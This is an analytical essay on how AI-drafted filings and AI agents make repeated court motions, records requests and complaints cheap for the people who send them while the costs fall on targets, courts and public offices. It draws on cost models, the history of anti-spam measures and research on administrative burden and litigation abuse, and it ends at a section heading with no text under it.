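# How Cheap AI Persistence Shifts Costs onto Targeted People

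## What cheap AI persistence is and whom it costs

Cheap persistence means repeating a contact, filing or request many times at almost no cost to the sender. Spammers have worked this way for decades. AI systems have extended it to court papers, records requests and formal complaints, which used to take a person, often a paid professional, hours to write, and which the recipients still have to read and answer.

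Suppose two people who ran a catering business together fall out over what the equipment was worth. One of them sues and hands the dispute to an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as sending email or filling in forms. Over the next month, his former partner receives eleven court motions (formal requests for a judge's order), six demands for documents and twenty-three emails. Each is courteous and fluent, and refers correctly to the earlier ones. He spends perhaps two hours on the dispute that month, mostly approving drafts, while she loses most of her evenings and pays a lawyer to answer the motions.

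He is the sender, the person or organisation on whose behalf the contacts go out, even if he wrote none of them. She is the target, the person or organisation that has to spend time or money because of them. A court or a town council can also be a target. She can't simply ignore him because she has a duty to respond, meaning a legal or practical rule under which ignoring a filing or request leaves the recipient worse off. Litigation is the clearest example. The law firm Akerman notes that defendants must answer even frivolous filings to preserve their claims and defences, and compares the result to a hamster wheel. The twenty-three emails create a weaker duty. Any of them may contain a settlement offer or a real deadline, so she can't safely delete them unread. An advertisement from a stranger creates no such duty and takes her a few seconds to deal with.

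### What AI changed and what it left alone

Before chatbots, lawyers' fees did much to keep legal documents short. *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports a September 2026 speech to a conference on legal costs by Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor (the minister responsible for the courts in England and Wales). Buckland said that long-windedness used to have a natural limit because "someone had to pay the lawyer to produce submissions", but that AI had removed this limit and "the machine never gets tired". A lawyer might also tell a client that an argument was not worth making. In a speech reported by Law Gazette, Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, said that people used to go first to a lawyer, if they could find and afford one, and now go first to ChatGPT or Copilot.

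For people without a lawyer, the limit was the difficulty of bringing a case. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, write that opening a civil case in a US federal court requires finding the correct basis for the court's jurisdiction, stating enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, and following procedures that vary with the type of case. They think this difficulty explains why the share of litigants who represent themselves barely changed in the two decades before capable chatbots arrived.

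AI has taken over more than drafting. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes what agents can now do for someone dealing with an official body. They can keep the whole history of a case in memory, watch for deadlines, submit replies on their own, chase progress, handle rejections and make follow-up calls. Most of this is help for ordinary citizens. But human campaigns used to stall at these same tasks, because the sender forgot a date, lost track, or got bored or embarrassed.

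It is less clear how much of this senders already use. In nearly all the demand surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected from public services, AI wrote the text and a person did everything else by hand. They acknowledge that this may understate AI's use in other tasks, because officials notice a strangely long letter far more easily than a neatly completed form. Still, the hypothetical agent that runs a dispute from start to finish goes beyond the documented cases.

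Much less has changed for the people who receive AI-generated filings. In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal, ruling in a case where a self-represented party had used AI to prepare his submissions, wrote that "Judges are a limited human resource" and would not always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, also quotes the law professor Amy Salyzyn, who has heard from judges and tribunal members about very long material they must receive and consider. Courts can't easily add judges to handle the work. Shah and Levy note that a magazine can hire more editors when submissions increase, whereas only an act of Congress can add federal judges. Opposing lawyers have the same problem. Sophia Ficarrotta, an attorney in Washington state who represents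 victims of intimate partner violence, told the news site Futurism that opponents' use of AI "triples the amount of paperwork" she has to go through.

The target can use AI too, to some extent, and a chatbot that summarises forty documents and drafts replies would give the former partner back some of her evenings. But a mistake by the AI can do her more harm than it does the sender. He usually loses only the one motion if it is nonsense, unless the judge penalises him for it, while she may lose the case if her software overlooks the one motion that matters. So she or her lawyer still has to spend time checking the software's work.

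Research on public administration has terms for the burdens she faces. In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) use the title phrase for the costs that people bear when they deal with the state, and sort them into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what a procedure is and how it applies to you. Compliance costs are the work of following it: forms, documents, answers to official demands. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and a sense of lost control. They had welfare claimants and other citizens in mind, and they insist that many burdens serve legitimate purposes. The concept also applies to the catering dispute, except that there a private person imposes the burden through the state's procedures. She must learn what each motion means, produce the answers, and live with not knowing what will arrive tomorrow. Schmitz and colleagues use the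 same three headings to show which burdens agents take off the user, but this does not relieve the person who must reply.

### Three situations that recipients confuse

A stack of forty fluent documents can have different causes. The sender may be deliberately wearing the target down, and he hardly cares whether any one motion succeeds because his aim is to take up her time. Or he may be sincere and unable to stop. He believes that the court has misunderstood, his chatbot writes a new argument every time he asks, and he sees each refusal as another mistake to correct. Or forty people may each have made one request in the same month because AI had made asking easy.

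Most of what public offices see is probably of this last sort. Schmitz and colleagues call a surge that strains a service "agentic flooding". They found that such surges came mainly from ordinary users acting in good faith, with some individuals cheating for gain and a few organised campaigns. Court data are consistent with this. *Artificial Access to Justice*, a study of complaints filed by self-represented litigants, found that those flagged as AI-drafted came disproportionately from first-time filers. However, a complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit, and a campaign like the invented one would mostly take place after that. The finding is therefore little evidence of how many motions a person files during a lawsuit.

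The recipient has trouble telling these cases apart because the old clues have stopped working. Length once suggested obsession or money, and tone once suggested malice. Griffin described filings that were "unduly lengthy and verbose" and increasingly aggressive, and she attributed both traits to growing AI use. If she is right, an angry letter may reflect the software more than the person who sent it. The facts that would settle the question are outside the document: whether the sender has already lost on this point, whether anyone explained why, and whether forty names belong to forty people with separate grievances. Even a count of names can mislead, since Schmitz and colleagues found organised campaigns that included mass submissions of freedom-of-information requests and of challenges to voters' registrations.

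The categories also overlap, and a sincere litigant can become vindictive after enough defeats. The target spends the same hours whatever the sender's motive. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes Amr Abouelmagd, who had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to help write his many motions in a cross-border custody case. In December 2025, Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court issued an order in his favor. Few people would call his motions abuse, but his ex-wife, who also had no lawyer, still had to deal with them.

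The remedy depends heavily on motive and number, though. Against a deliberate campaign, a court can make the individual pay the other side's legal costs or get permission before filing anything new. Courts reserve the second order mainly for vexatious litigants, people whom a court has found to repeatedly file meritless or harassing cases or motions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advises businesses to seek such orders only with a documented pattern of abusive filings, since neither the number of claims nor the lack of a lawyer proves abuse by itself. For sincere litigants, Buckland would start with information. He wants judges to say at the outset that anyone who uses AI must check the result, and that unreasonable expense may count against them later. He says someone who believes an AI-generated legal proposition "may need some education", while someone who keeps citing a case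 after learning that it does not exist "is behaving very differently".

Neither remedy helps with requests from forty separate people. Answering them takes an office with enough capacity, but institutions are tempted to make asking harder instead. Arbel (2025), a law professor at the University of Alabama, writes that judges and legislatures have often met floods of litigation by adjusting what he calls "legal thermostats", changes to procedure and even to the substance of the law that slow the flow of cases and shrink everybody's rights. Some of the people whom AI has brought into the system have good claims. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* takes Shah and Levy's federal figures as a hint that AI may be helping people get to court without attorneys, though Shah and Levy did not adopt that reading. An institution that mistakes many separate people for one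 harasser shuts out those with good claims. If a court makes the opposite mistake, the catering partner has to keep answering motions because the court treats each one as a fresh request from a member of the public.

### Paper terrorism

People were wearing each other down with documents long before chatbots. In the United States, the best-known users of this tactic are sovereign citizens, a loose movement of people who hold that the government has no lawful authority over them. The method they favour most is the false lien. A lien is a recorded claim on someone's property for a debt, and it can keep the owner from selling until the matter is resolved. Lentz recounts in *Liability to Lien On* that in the summer of 2024, an Indiana man whom the county was prosecuting after a traffic stop recorded $20 million liens on the homes of the prosecutor and a judge. He took a homemade form to the recorder's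 office and paid $50, and state law required the recorder to accept it. He could never have collected the money, but the prosecutor and the judge had to go to court to clear their titles. Under Indiana law, he had committed no crime. The FBI calls such tactics "paper terrorism".

An office that records an absurd claim is usually following the law. *State Strategies to Subvert Fraudulent Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) Filings* (2025), a report by the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS), explains that the model law on secured lending lets filing offices check only the form and the fee, not whether the debt exists. At least 27 states have since given their offices some power to refuse filings. Clearing a bogus entry can cost the victim thousands of dollars and take months or years. In an investigation excerpted on a Claremont McKenna College site, Melody Gutierrez of the *Los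 Angeles Times* found that recording a lien online in California costs $5 and that the state does not notify the person named as the debtor. Some victims therefore don't learn that they have to respond until a lender turns them down. Some have gone bankrupt, according to *Paper Terrorism*, by the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which tracks extremist groups. The people who file these claims also file bogus lawsuits and report their enemies to the tax authorities for hiding income.

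Fees, effort and skill limited this kind of filing. Fees were the weakest limit, since $5 or $50 will not stop an angry man. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, according to Shah and Levy, but that covers the whole case, and further motions are generally free. Effort mattered more, because someone had to write each document and often file it in person. Skill was scarce enough that people could sell it. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Militia Tactic*, from 1997, cites a California Senate study which estimated that hundreds of residents had attended one woman's seminars, after which many began producing their own bogus liens and cheques. NASS reports that numerous websites still sell how-to kits or training for large fees.

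These limits were never tight. One Arizona county recorder received more than 1,400 sovereign-citizen filings in a single year, according to SPLC. NASS attributes the recent growth in bogus filings to the spread of the movement and to prison inmates who adopted the tactic, and does not mention AI. Schmitz and colleagues nonetheless think that the cost and trouble of filing kept vexatious litigants rare enough for courts to handle case by case, and that agents could make them much more common. For now, that is an inference from filing becoming easier, but a reasonable one, because a chatbot supplies most of the effort and skill, leaving only the fee.

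Few people had the skill to draft convincing legal documents, which made bogus filings easier for clerks to spot. NASS's list of warning signs includes names broken up with colons, thumbprints in red ink or blood, and signatures followed by "Sovereign Living Soul". A practised clerk could recognise such a filing in seconds, even where the law required the office to record it. Chatbots produce paperwork that, as Futurism noted, looks legitimate at first glance, so a lawyer or judge has to read much further to find out that it isn't.

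## How the sender's cost compares with the target's

A little arithmetic makes the imbalance in the catering dispute easier to see. Let S be what the campaign costs the sender and T what it costs the target:

S = F + n·s

T = n·p·r

F is the one-off fee for opening the case, n is the number of filings, and s is the cost of producing each one, counting the sender's own time as money. The target has to answer a share p of the filings, and each answer costs her r. The value of p reflects her duty to respond, so it is near 1 for court motions and near 0 for advertisements.

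Only F has an official price. Opening a case in US federal court cost $405 until December 1, 2026, when the administrative part of the fee rose from $55 to $61, according to the Judicial Conference's *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules*. It now costs $411. The other figures are assumptions. Suppose he files forty motions in less than four months, at eleven a month, and she must answer half of them at $900 each, perhaps two or three hours of a lawyer's time. Suppose also that a motion used to cost him $150, mostly for evenings spent drafting, and that with an AI agent it costs him $5, for the few minutes he needs to approve it.

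At $150 a motion, the sender spends $411 + 40 × $150 = $6,411. At $5 a motion, he spends $611. The target spends 40 × 0.5 × $900 = $18,000 in both cases, so the drop in price raises her cost per dollar he spends from about $2.80 to about $29.50.

These ratios depend heavily on the guesses about her costs. If each answer cost $300 and only a quarter of the motions needed one, she would spend $3,000, and before AI he would have lost more than she did. But the change in the ratio doesn't depend on those guesses. Her costs are the same before and after AI, so they cancel out, and the ratio rises by a factor of about ten. The factor would be smaller if AI saved him less than the example assumes.

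The fee is now two-thirds of his spending, up from 6 percent, but it is no obstacle to later motions because they carry no fee. His forty-first motion costs him $5 and her $450 on average. The more he files, the closer the ratio of her cost to his gets to p·r/s, which is 90 with AI and was 3 without it. For senders who never pay the fee, the ratio is 90 from the start. They include most defendants, since whoever opens the case pays the fee, and plaintiffs whom the court excuses because they are poor.

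Assuming the sender still files only forty motions probably understates the problem. The $6,411 that used to buy forty would now buy 1,200, and answering half of those would cost the target $540,000. A judge would surely step in long before that, but the sender's budget would no longer limit the number of motions.

### Filing for money

A sender who wants money can get it with a weak case if fighting the case would cost the target more than settling it. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) shows how this works between two people who each care only about money and know each other's position. The plaintiff pays $25 to file a claim for $1,000 that he has a 1 percent chance of winning at trial. If the defendant ignores it, she loses the $1,000 by default. If she spends $200 to defend herself, he drops the case, because a trial would cost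 him $100 and his chance of winning is worth only $10.

The plaintiff demands $180, and the defendant pays. She knows he would never go to trial, but making him give up would cost her $200. In the model, such a suit is worth filing whenever filing costs less than defending and the sum claimed is larger than both costs. This result depends on the rule that a defendant who doesn't respond loses.

Cheaper filing by itself adds little, since $25 was already far below $200. AI matters more at the next step. Suppose it cuts the plaintiff's cost of continuing from $100 to $5. No trial will cost $5, but getting a ruling on written arguments might. His 1 percent chance is still worth $10, so he now gains by continuing. The most she would pay to settle rises only from $200 to $210 under Rosenberg and Shavell's formula. But paying for a defence no longer makes him drop the case, and that was her one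 reliable way to end it without paying him.

Rasmusen (1998), in a survey of nuisance-suit theory, describes an older way to get the same effect. A plaintiff who has already paid most of his legal costs, for instance by keeping a lawyer on salary, can credibly threaten to go to trial because the trial costs him little extra. Rasmusen adds that this works only if the plaintiff has no other use for the lawyer's time. An AI subscription meets that condition better than a salaried lawyer does, because the software can draft one more motion and still be available for other work.

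Rosenberg and Shavell also pointed out that a case offers many later chances to impose costs, such as by demanding documents that are expensive to prepare. They concluded that whoever can impose large costs on the other side can expect a better settlement. In the catering dispute, the threat is worth up to $18,000 to the sender, whatever the equipment was worth.

In their model, a strong remedy is to make the loser pay both sides' costs, as English courts generally do. Defending then costs the target nothing, so she has no reason to settle and nobody files a nuisance suit. This still works when AI makes suing nearly free, because the plaintiff has a 99 percent chance of having to pay her $200, a sum AI has not reduced. The remedy is weaker in practice because a sender with no money can ignore the bill and, as Rosenberg and Shavell note, winners in Britain usually don't recover everything.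 They also declined to recommend the rule, since it encourages people with very strong claims to sue and might increase litigation overall.

Such remedies are hard to limit to nuisance suits, because the same mechanism helps people with good small claims. In another of their examples, the plaintiff has a 70 percent chance of winning $300, but a trial would cost him $250. He would never go to trial, yet he can settle for up to $200 because the defendant also wants to avoid her costs. Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants bar settlement in advance, which would leave a nuisance plaintiff with nothing to collect. In *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, Sichelman objected that this would also shut out people with legitimate claims.

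Large defendants can discourage future plaintiffs by building a reputation for refusing to settle. They can also spread their costs across suits. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine 1,000 related suits that share $20,000 of preparation and need $50 of separate work each, for an average of $70 per suit. Neither defence helps the former catering partner much. Her one opponent is not watching how she treats others, and each of his motions raises something new, so she has little preparation to share among them.

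### Filing to hurt

Someone who wants to hurt his opponent doesn't need a settlement to find a campaign worthwhile. If he values each dollar she loses at b dollars, the campaign is worth its cost to him when b·T, the value he puts on her total cost, is greater than his own cost S, or b > S/T. In the example, S/T falls from about 0.36 to about 0.03, so he used to have to be willing to spend 36 cents to cost her a dollar, and now 3 cents is enough. Once he has paid the fee, the threshold for each further motion is lower still, having fallen from 33 cents to about one cent.

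The number of new senders depends on how many people would spend 3 cents, but not 36, to cost their target a dollar. That number can't be calculated from the model, and estimating it would take survey or court data. The model does suggest that new senders would be less bitter, on average, than existing ones, and so perhaps easier to deter. Even a 5 percent chance that a judge orders the sender to pay the target $18,000 adds $900 to his expected cost, more than everything else he spends.

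The same arithmetic applies to the sincere litigant who can't stop. He files a motion when he thinks its chance of success, multiplied by what success is worth to him, exceeds the cost of filing. When a motion cost $150, he had to believe he had more than a 15 percent chance of winning a ruling worth $1,000 to him. At $5, he needs to believe he has more than a 0.5 percent chance, and almost anyone who feels wronged believes that.

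### The cost to people in the same queue

T leaves out everyone except the target. Shavell (1981), in *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, pointed out that a plaintiff weighs only his own legal expenses, so suing looks cheaper to him than it is for society. He ignores the court's time and the delay for everyone whose case waits behind his. He also tends to ignore the good that a suit can do for others, such as deterring careless conduct, so it doesn't follow that there are too many suits.

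Suppose each of the forty motions takes the judge two hours, for a total of eighty hours, or two working weeks. If the judge's calendar is already full, a hundred cases behind this one may each wait up to two weeks longer. If that delay costs $200 per case, the total is $20,000, more than the target spends. These figures are again assumptions, and the total depends almost entirely on how full the calendar is.

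US federal courts show little sign of such delay so far, although their work has grown. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which include both sides' filings and the judge's orders, in the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, cases with a self-represented party had 23.3 entries on average, up from 16.9 before AI. Yet the share of these cases that finished within 180 days stayed in its usual range. Judges may be working longer hours or giving each filing less attention, but these data wouldn't show either. Judges can't easily use AI to catch up, since the guidance that Shah and Levy describe bars federal judges from drafting opinions with it.

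### What happened with spam

Email had this imbalance first. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants who advertised through them took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm per dollar of revenue. This ratio uses revenue rather than the senders' spending, so it isn't the same as T/S, but it shows that a business can keep going while imposing costs far larger than its income.

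In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that a sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle before the recipient's mail program accepts a message. Solving it might take ten seconds, and checking the answer a hundredth of a second. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so the sender can't reuse an answer, and a million messages take a million times as much computing as one.

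Dwork and Naor tried to spare honest senders from having to solve puzzles. People could keep a list of correspondents whose mail came through without one. Approved bulk senders, such as a conference announcing a call for papers, could pay a fee to have a trusted agent solve the puzzles using a secret shortcut. In the model, the scheme raises s for strangers but not for friends.

Laurie and Clayton raised the objection in 2004, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*. They calculated that making spam unprofitable would require a puzzle hard enough to limit each machine to about 2,000 messages a day. But spammers could also hijack other people's computers to solve the puzzles. If they controlled a million of them, cutting spam to 1 percent of email would require a limit of 250 messages a day, or nearly six minutes of computing per message.

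The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, apparently within the limits, but some users sent many more. Laurie and Clayton checked the limits against a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. After allowing for spammers' faster machines, they found that daily limits would have stopped 0.62 to 1.56 percent of customers from sending all their legitimate mail. Hourly limits would have inconvenienced 5 to 13 percent, since many people switch on a computer and send everything at once. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, answered that the system should require proof of work only for messages that a filter already suspects. That works as long as the filter can tell good mail from bad, which has become difficult with fluent legal documents.

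Computational postage would do even less against a sender with a single target, because it works by making large numbers of messages slow to send. At ten seconds each, forty messages take under seven minutes of computing. Even at Laurie and Clayton's strictest setting, they take less than four hours, and the sender doesn't have to be present.

Filtering was more useful against spam. Rao and Reiley wrote that spam would cost much more without the money that firms put into anti-spam technology. A filter can lower p with little risk to the recipient, because missing an advertisement does not lose anyone a lawsuit. But Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto (2008) found in *Spam* that filters alone may make things worse if spammers respond by sending many variants of each message, so that n rises as p falls.

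### What each safeguard changes

The formulas also help compare safeguards, since each safeguard acts on a different term. The table starts from the AI case, with motions at $5 each, and changes one term at a time. All the settings are assumptions.

| Safeguard | Term it changes | S | T | T/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $611 | $18,000 | 29.5 |
| $50 fee on each filing | s rises to $55 | $2,611 | $18,000 | 6.9 |
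| Cap of ten filings | n falls to 10 | $461 | $4,500 | 9.8 |
| Permission needed before filing | p falls to 0.05 | $611 | $1,800 | 2.9 |
| AI help for the target | r falls to $300 | $611 | $6,000 | 9.8 |

A fee on each filing would considerably raise the sender's cost relative to the target's, but it would save the target nothing unless the sender filed less. Filing would be worthwhile to the sender only if he valued each dollar the target lost at about 15 cents, up from 3 cents without the fee. That would deter someone with a mild grudge, but not someone obsessed or rich. Honest litigants would also pay the fee, which would add $200 for someone filing four motions.

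A cap protects the target even from a sender who doesn't care about money, and a cap of ten wouldn't affect the litigant with four motions. But a cap also gives the sender a reason to put more into each filing. Schmitz and colleagues distinguish surges in the number of requests from surges in their complexity, and think limits on the number are unlikely to ease surges in complexity. If the sender's ten motions became so long that each answer cost $1,800, the target would spend $9,000, twice what the table shows.

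Requiring permission has the largest effect in this example. With p at 0.05, she answers two motions out of forty, and the ratio returns to roughly its level before AI. But the court still has to read all forty requests, so some of the burden moves from her to the judge and the people waiting in the queue. Unlike a fee or a cap, the order applies only to one named person, but a judge has to decide that he deserves it.

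Fee shifting, a court order that makes one side pay the other's legal costs, doesn't fit in the table because it moves T from one side to the other. If the judge makes the sender pay for all the target's answers, he spends $18,611 and she ends up spending nothing. But she has to pay the $18,000 first, and she gets it back only if he has the money.

### Where the model breaks down

In the formulas, a filing that needs no answer costs the target nothing. That is nearly true of spam, but in the catering dispute the target has to open all twenty-three emails. Adding a sorting cost c for every item gives T = n·(c + p·r). If sorting an email takes $10 worth of her time and sending it costs the sender $5, she loses more than he does even if she answers none. If she can safely block him, c and p both fall to about zero, and further emails cost her almost nothing. So people who want to wear someone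 down have good reason to prefer channels the target can't close, such as a court case or a shared custody arrangement.

If the target also uses AI, her cost per answer in the table falls to a third, but she still spends almost ten dollars for each dollar the sender spends. AI would have to cut her cost per answer by over 90 percent, from $900 to about $86, to bring the ratio back to 2.8. Drafting might become that cheap, but the checking that she or her lawyer still has to do probably would not.

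She could also use AI to file her own motions. Her cost per motion would also fall to $5, and he would have to answer them. This might frighten him into stopping, or it might double the paperwork. Shah and Levy's docket counts fit the second outcome somewhat better. Where both sides have lawyers, entries in the first 180 days rose from 18.2 to 22.5 per case, and they warn of an arms race in which both sides write more without settling more disputes. The counts don't show who provoked whom, and the rise may not be a reaction, since drafting got cheaper for both sides at the same time.

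An agency has less scope to retaliate, because it can't flood a citizen with counterclaims to make him stop. Shah and Levy note that AI drafting has lowered the cost of suing an agency but not the agency's cost of responding. An agency can save more than a private person by reusing its answers, as in Rosenberg and Shavell's example of 1,000 related suits, but only when the requests resemble one another. An AI system that tailors each request to its sender's circumstances reduces that saving.

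## What repeated demands do to the people who must answer

The formulas assume that the target answers every demand that needs an answer and spends r each time. People under pressure often don't. They miss a deadline, leave an envelope unopened for a week, or drop a claim they would have won. The best measurements of this behaviour come from welfare programmes, where the burdens are far lighter than forty court motions and usually nobody is trying to wear people down.

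Moynihan and colleagues divide burdens into learning, compliance and psychological costs. They draw on behavioural research to explain why a requirement that seems minor to the official who wrote it can have dramatic effects on the people who must meet it. People give too much weight to the present, so they may put off an hour of filling in forms even when the benefit is worth far more. Too many choices can stop them from deciding. They also want control over their own affairs, and they care at least as much about whether a procedure treats them fairly as about its outcome.

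### What a few extra minutes can do

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people with severe disabilities, and its local field offices help them apply. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) estimates the effect of closing 118 of these offices by comparing areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. In the affected areas, applications fell by 10 percent and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 percent. The effect lasted at least two years.

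After an office closed, people could still apply by phone, and in some cases online, and the same state examiners still decided the medical question. Driving to the next office took about ten minutes longer, but distance explained only 4 percent of the fall in applications. Crowding at the neighbouring offices explained 54 percent, even though walk-in visitors waited only 4.8 minutes longer on average and applications took only 3.4 more days to process. Other burdens of switching offices explained the rest. Deshpande and Li calculate that people on the verge of applying acted as if an hour of their time were worth $100, which is high given that the closings discouraged people with low earnings the most. If the catering partner feels the same way about her evenings, pricing them at her hourly wage understates what she loses.

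The office closings appear to have put off mostly people with valid claims. Each quarter, a typical affected zip code had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards. Unless the closings also hurt people who did apply, about four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded. This is the opposite of the effect the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser described in 1982, when they proposed that hassle can be useful because it puts off people with weak claims, who have better things to do with their time.

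An experiment in Indonesia that Deshpande and Li cite supports Nichols and Zeckhauser, since requiring households to apply in person for a welfare programme mainly screened out the better-off. Who gets screened out probably depends on the kind of hassle. A queue most deters people whose time is valuable, while a confusing form most deters people who find forms hard. Legal papers are mostly hard to answer in the same way as a confusing form, so there is little reason to think the targets who give up are the ones in the wrong.

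The office closings are also relevant to the people in the queue behind the catering dispute. If AI-written requests slow down a public office, some of those who give up will be honest claimants who made ordinary requests.

Deadlines can do similar damage. SNAP, the main US food-aid programme, periodically requires households to show again that they qualify, partly through an interview. Households given a late interview date have less time to reschedule if they miss it. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, found that a late date reduced successful recertification by 22 percent. If the process removed only people who no longer qualified, the date would make no difference. Households that dropped out because of a late date lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year. Most came back quickly, but a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a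 year, and those who dropped out were as needy as the average participant.

The Urban Institute's *Paperwork Burdens Cost One in Eight Working-Age SNAP Recipients Their Benefits* (2025) reports that nearly one in four adults in SNAP households had benefits stopped or interrupted, most often because of paperwork, missed notices or too little time to recertify. This survey estimate is weaker evidence about causes than the comparison of interview dates, but it suggests that the problem is common.

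In their review, *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, Herd and Moynihan (2025) conclude that these burdens can substantially limit people's access to services they are legally entitled to. They add that people with the fewest resources and the greatest needs may struggle most. In a private dispute, the same pattern would favour a sender who picks a target poorer or less educated than himself, even if both have the same software.

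Help can also have large effects. Moynihan and colleagues report that when the US tax authority sent reminders to people who seemed to qualify for a tax credit for low earners, claims among those who had not claimed at first rose by 41 percent. Simple reminders worked better than complex ones. So a chatbot that explains a motion in plain words might keep some targets from giving up, although the people who received the tax reminders did not face an opponent who could send another motion the next day.

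### Losing by not answering

Companies that collect consumer debts sue in bulk in US state courts, and most of the people they sue never respond. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, in the places with data, more than 70 percent of debt collection suits over the previous decade ended in default judgment, where the court rules for the company because the defendant did not answer or appear. Fewer than 10 percent of defendants had a lawyer, while nearly all the companies did.

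These figures show that a plaintiff who files cheaply and in large numbers can expect many defendants not to respond, which Rosenberg and Shavell's model depends on. They don't show how many people lost a case they could have won. Some owed the money and saw no point in contesting it, and others may never have received the papers. Homonoff and Somerville's study better separates missed deadlines from weak cases, though losing food aid for a few weeks is easier to undo than a court judgment.

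A debt defendant usually has one suit to answer, but the catering partner in the example has twenty motions, each with a deadline. If she has a 2 percent chance of missing any one deadline, the chance that she misses at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. With four motions, it would be about 8 percent. Missing one deadline seldom loses the whole case, and a court may excuse the mistake. However, the calculation assumes that her chance of missing each deadline stays at 2 percent, and it probably rises as she gets tired.

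### Former partners in court

The research closest to the catering dispute concerns people who have left violent relationships. For *Paper Abuse*, Miller and Smolter (2011) interviewed women who had left such relationships, along with lawyers and other practitioners. "Paper abuse" is their term for the frivolous lawsuits, false reports of child abuse and similar tactics men used to keep exerting power over former partners, force them into contact and cost them money. For a follow-up article, Miller and Smolter (2012) interviewed ten women, for two to three hours each, who had been out of the relationship for at least two years. The women brought up the legal tactics even without direct prompting. Each return to court meant taking time off work, arranging transport and child care, and facing the man again.

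*Legal systems abuse and coercive control* (Douglas, 2017) draws on interviews with 65 women in Brisbane, Australia, who had turned to the legal system because of a violent partner. Thirty of them described the partner's litigation as a continuation of the abuse. One woman, whom Douglas calls Felicity, was forced to take leave from work because her former partner had applied for a protection order against her. She paid solicitors $10,000 and then paid for a barrister, and her former partner withdrew the application on the day of the hearing. Another woman spent more than $10,000 on a single ten-hour mediation session. A third went to court every six weeks for a year before a judge heard her own application for protection.

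Many of these women won but did not get back what they had spent. The former partner of one woman, whom Douglas calls Alex, sued her for defamation and lost. The court ordered him to pay her costs, but he never did, and she decided not to pursue the money because that would mean more contact with him through the courts. So fee shifting can fail even when the sender has money, if collecting it gives him another round of litigation. Alex also heard him tell a court that he wanted two charges against him heard separately because the more often he got her into court, the better for him.

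A sender can also be careless about deadlines without losing much. Ingrid had moved to a women's refuge, and her former partner would not release her from their shared lease. She asked a tribunal to remove her name and won when he failed to appear. He then said he had the wrong time for the hearing, and the tribunal put her name back on the lease. The dispute outlasted the one-year lease, and while it went on she couldn't rent anywhere else because her record showed unpaid rent.

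Some targets give up claims of their own. Douglas cites research by Wangmann on men who respond to a woman's request for a protection order by requesting one against her. Some of the women were intimidated into withdrawing their requests or agreeing to orders against both parties. *The psychological impact on mothers who have experienced domestic violence* (Wilde, Sheeran and Douglas, 2023) reviewed 25 articles about mothers in family courts and identified long-term psychological consequences and having to relive the abuse as common themes. One woman in Douglas's study told her that "this ongoing legal battle is destroying me".

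These studies describe the harm well but give little evidence of how common it is. Douglas found her interviewees through support workers and lawyers, who are likely to know the worst cases, so 30 out of 65 does not show the rate among separating couples. She also heard only one side. *Postseparation Financial Abuse Perpetrated Through Government Systems* (Cook, Byrt and colleagues, 2024), a larger study with broadly similar findings, surveyed 540 separated parents in Australia. Women reported that former partners withheld child support and exploited the links between the family court, the tax system and benefit payments to threaten or control them. Men describe similar treatment in *Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland*, including harassment through solicitors, repeated delays and legal bills they had to pay themselves.

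All this happened when persistence still took a lot of work. Douglas cites a lawyer who had known litigants to quit their jobs to pursue a former partner full-time. Law360 reports that a man without a lawyer wrote motions of 30 or 40 pages against his ex-wife for nearly a decade, and timed new filings so that she would have to be in court on their child's birthday. Her lawyer, Carlson, said the experience was "a big part of why I left practice". A chatbot could now write a 40-page motion in a few minutes.

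### The people who keep complaining

Researchers have studied the senders much less. In 2004 the psychiatrists Grant Lester and Paul Mullen and their colleagues compared unusually persistent complainants with ordinary ones who had used Australian complaints services, in a study published in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. The persistent group made heavy demands on staff time and frightened some staff. They had also damaged their own finances and relationships. Unlike the ordinary complainants, they wanted vindication and retribution, whereas complaints services exist to put things right or pay compensation.

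If the sender wants a judge to declare that he was right all along, offering him money may not end the dispute. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, the catering partner could pay the sender to stop, but a sender who wants that ruling will keep writing until he gets it. Explaining the decision to him may not help either, though it takes little effort and does help some sincere people.

The damage that persistent complainants do to their own lives must have stopped some of them in the past, when they ran out of money or their spouses lost patience. AI could reduce that damage by saving them time, but it could equally let them continue for years longer. Lester and Mullen's study predates chatbots by almost two decades, so it doesn't help us choose between these possibilities.

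### How far the findings carry over

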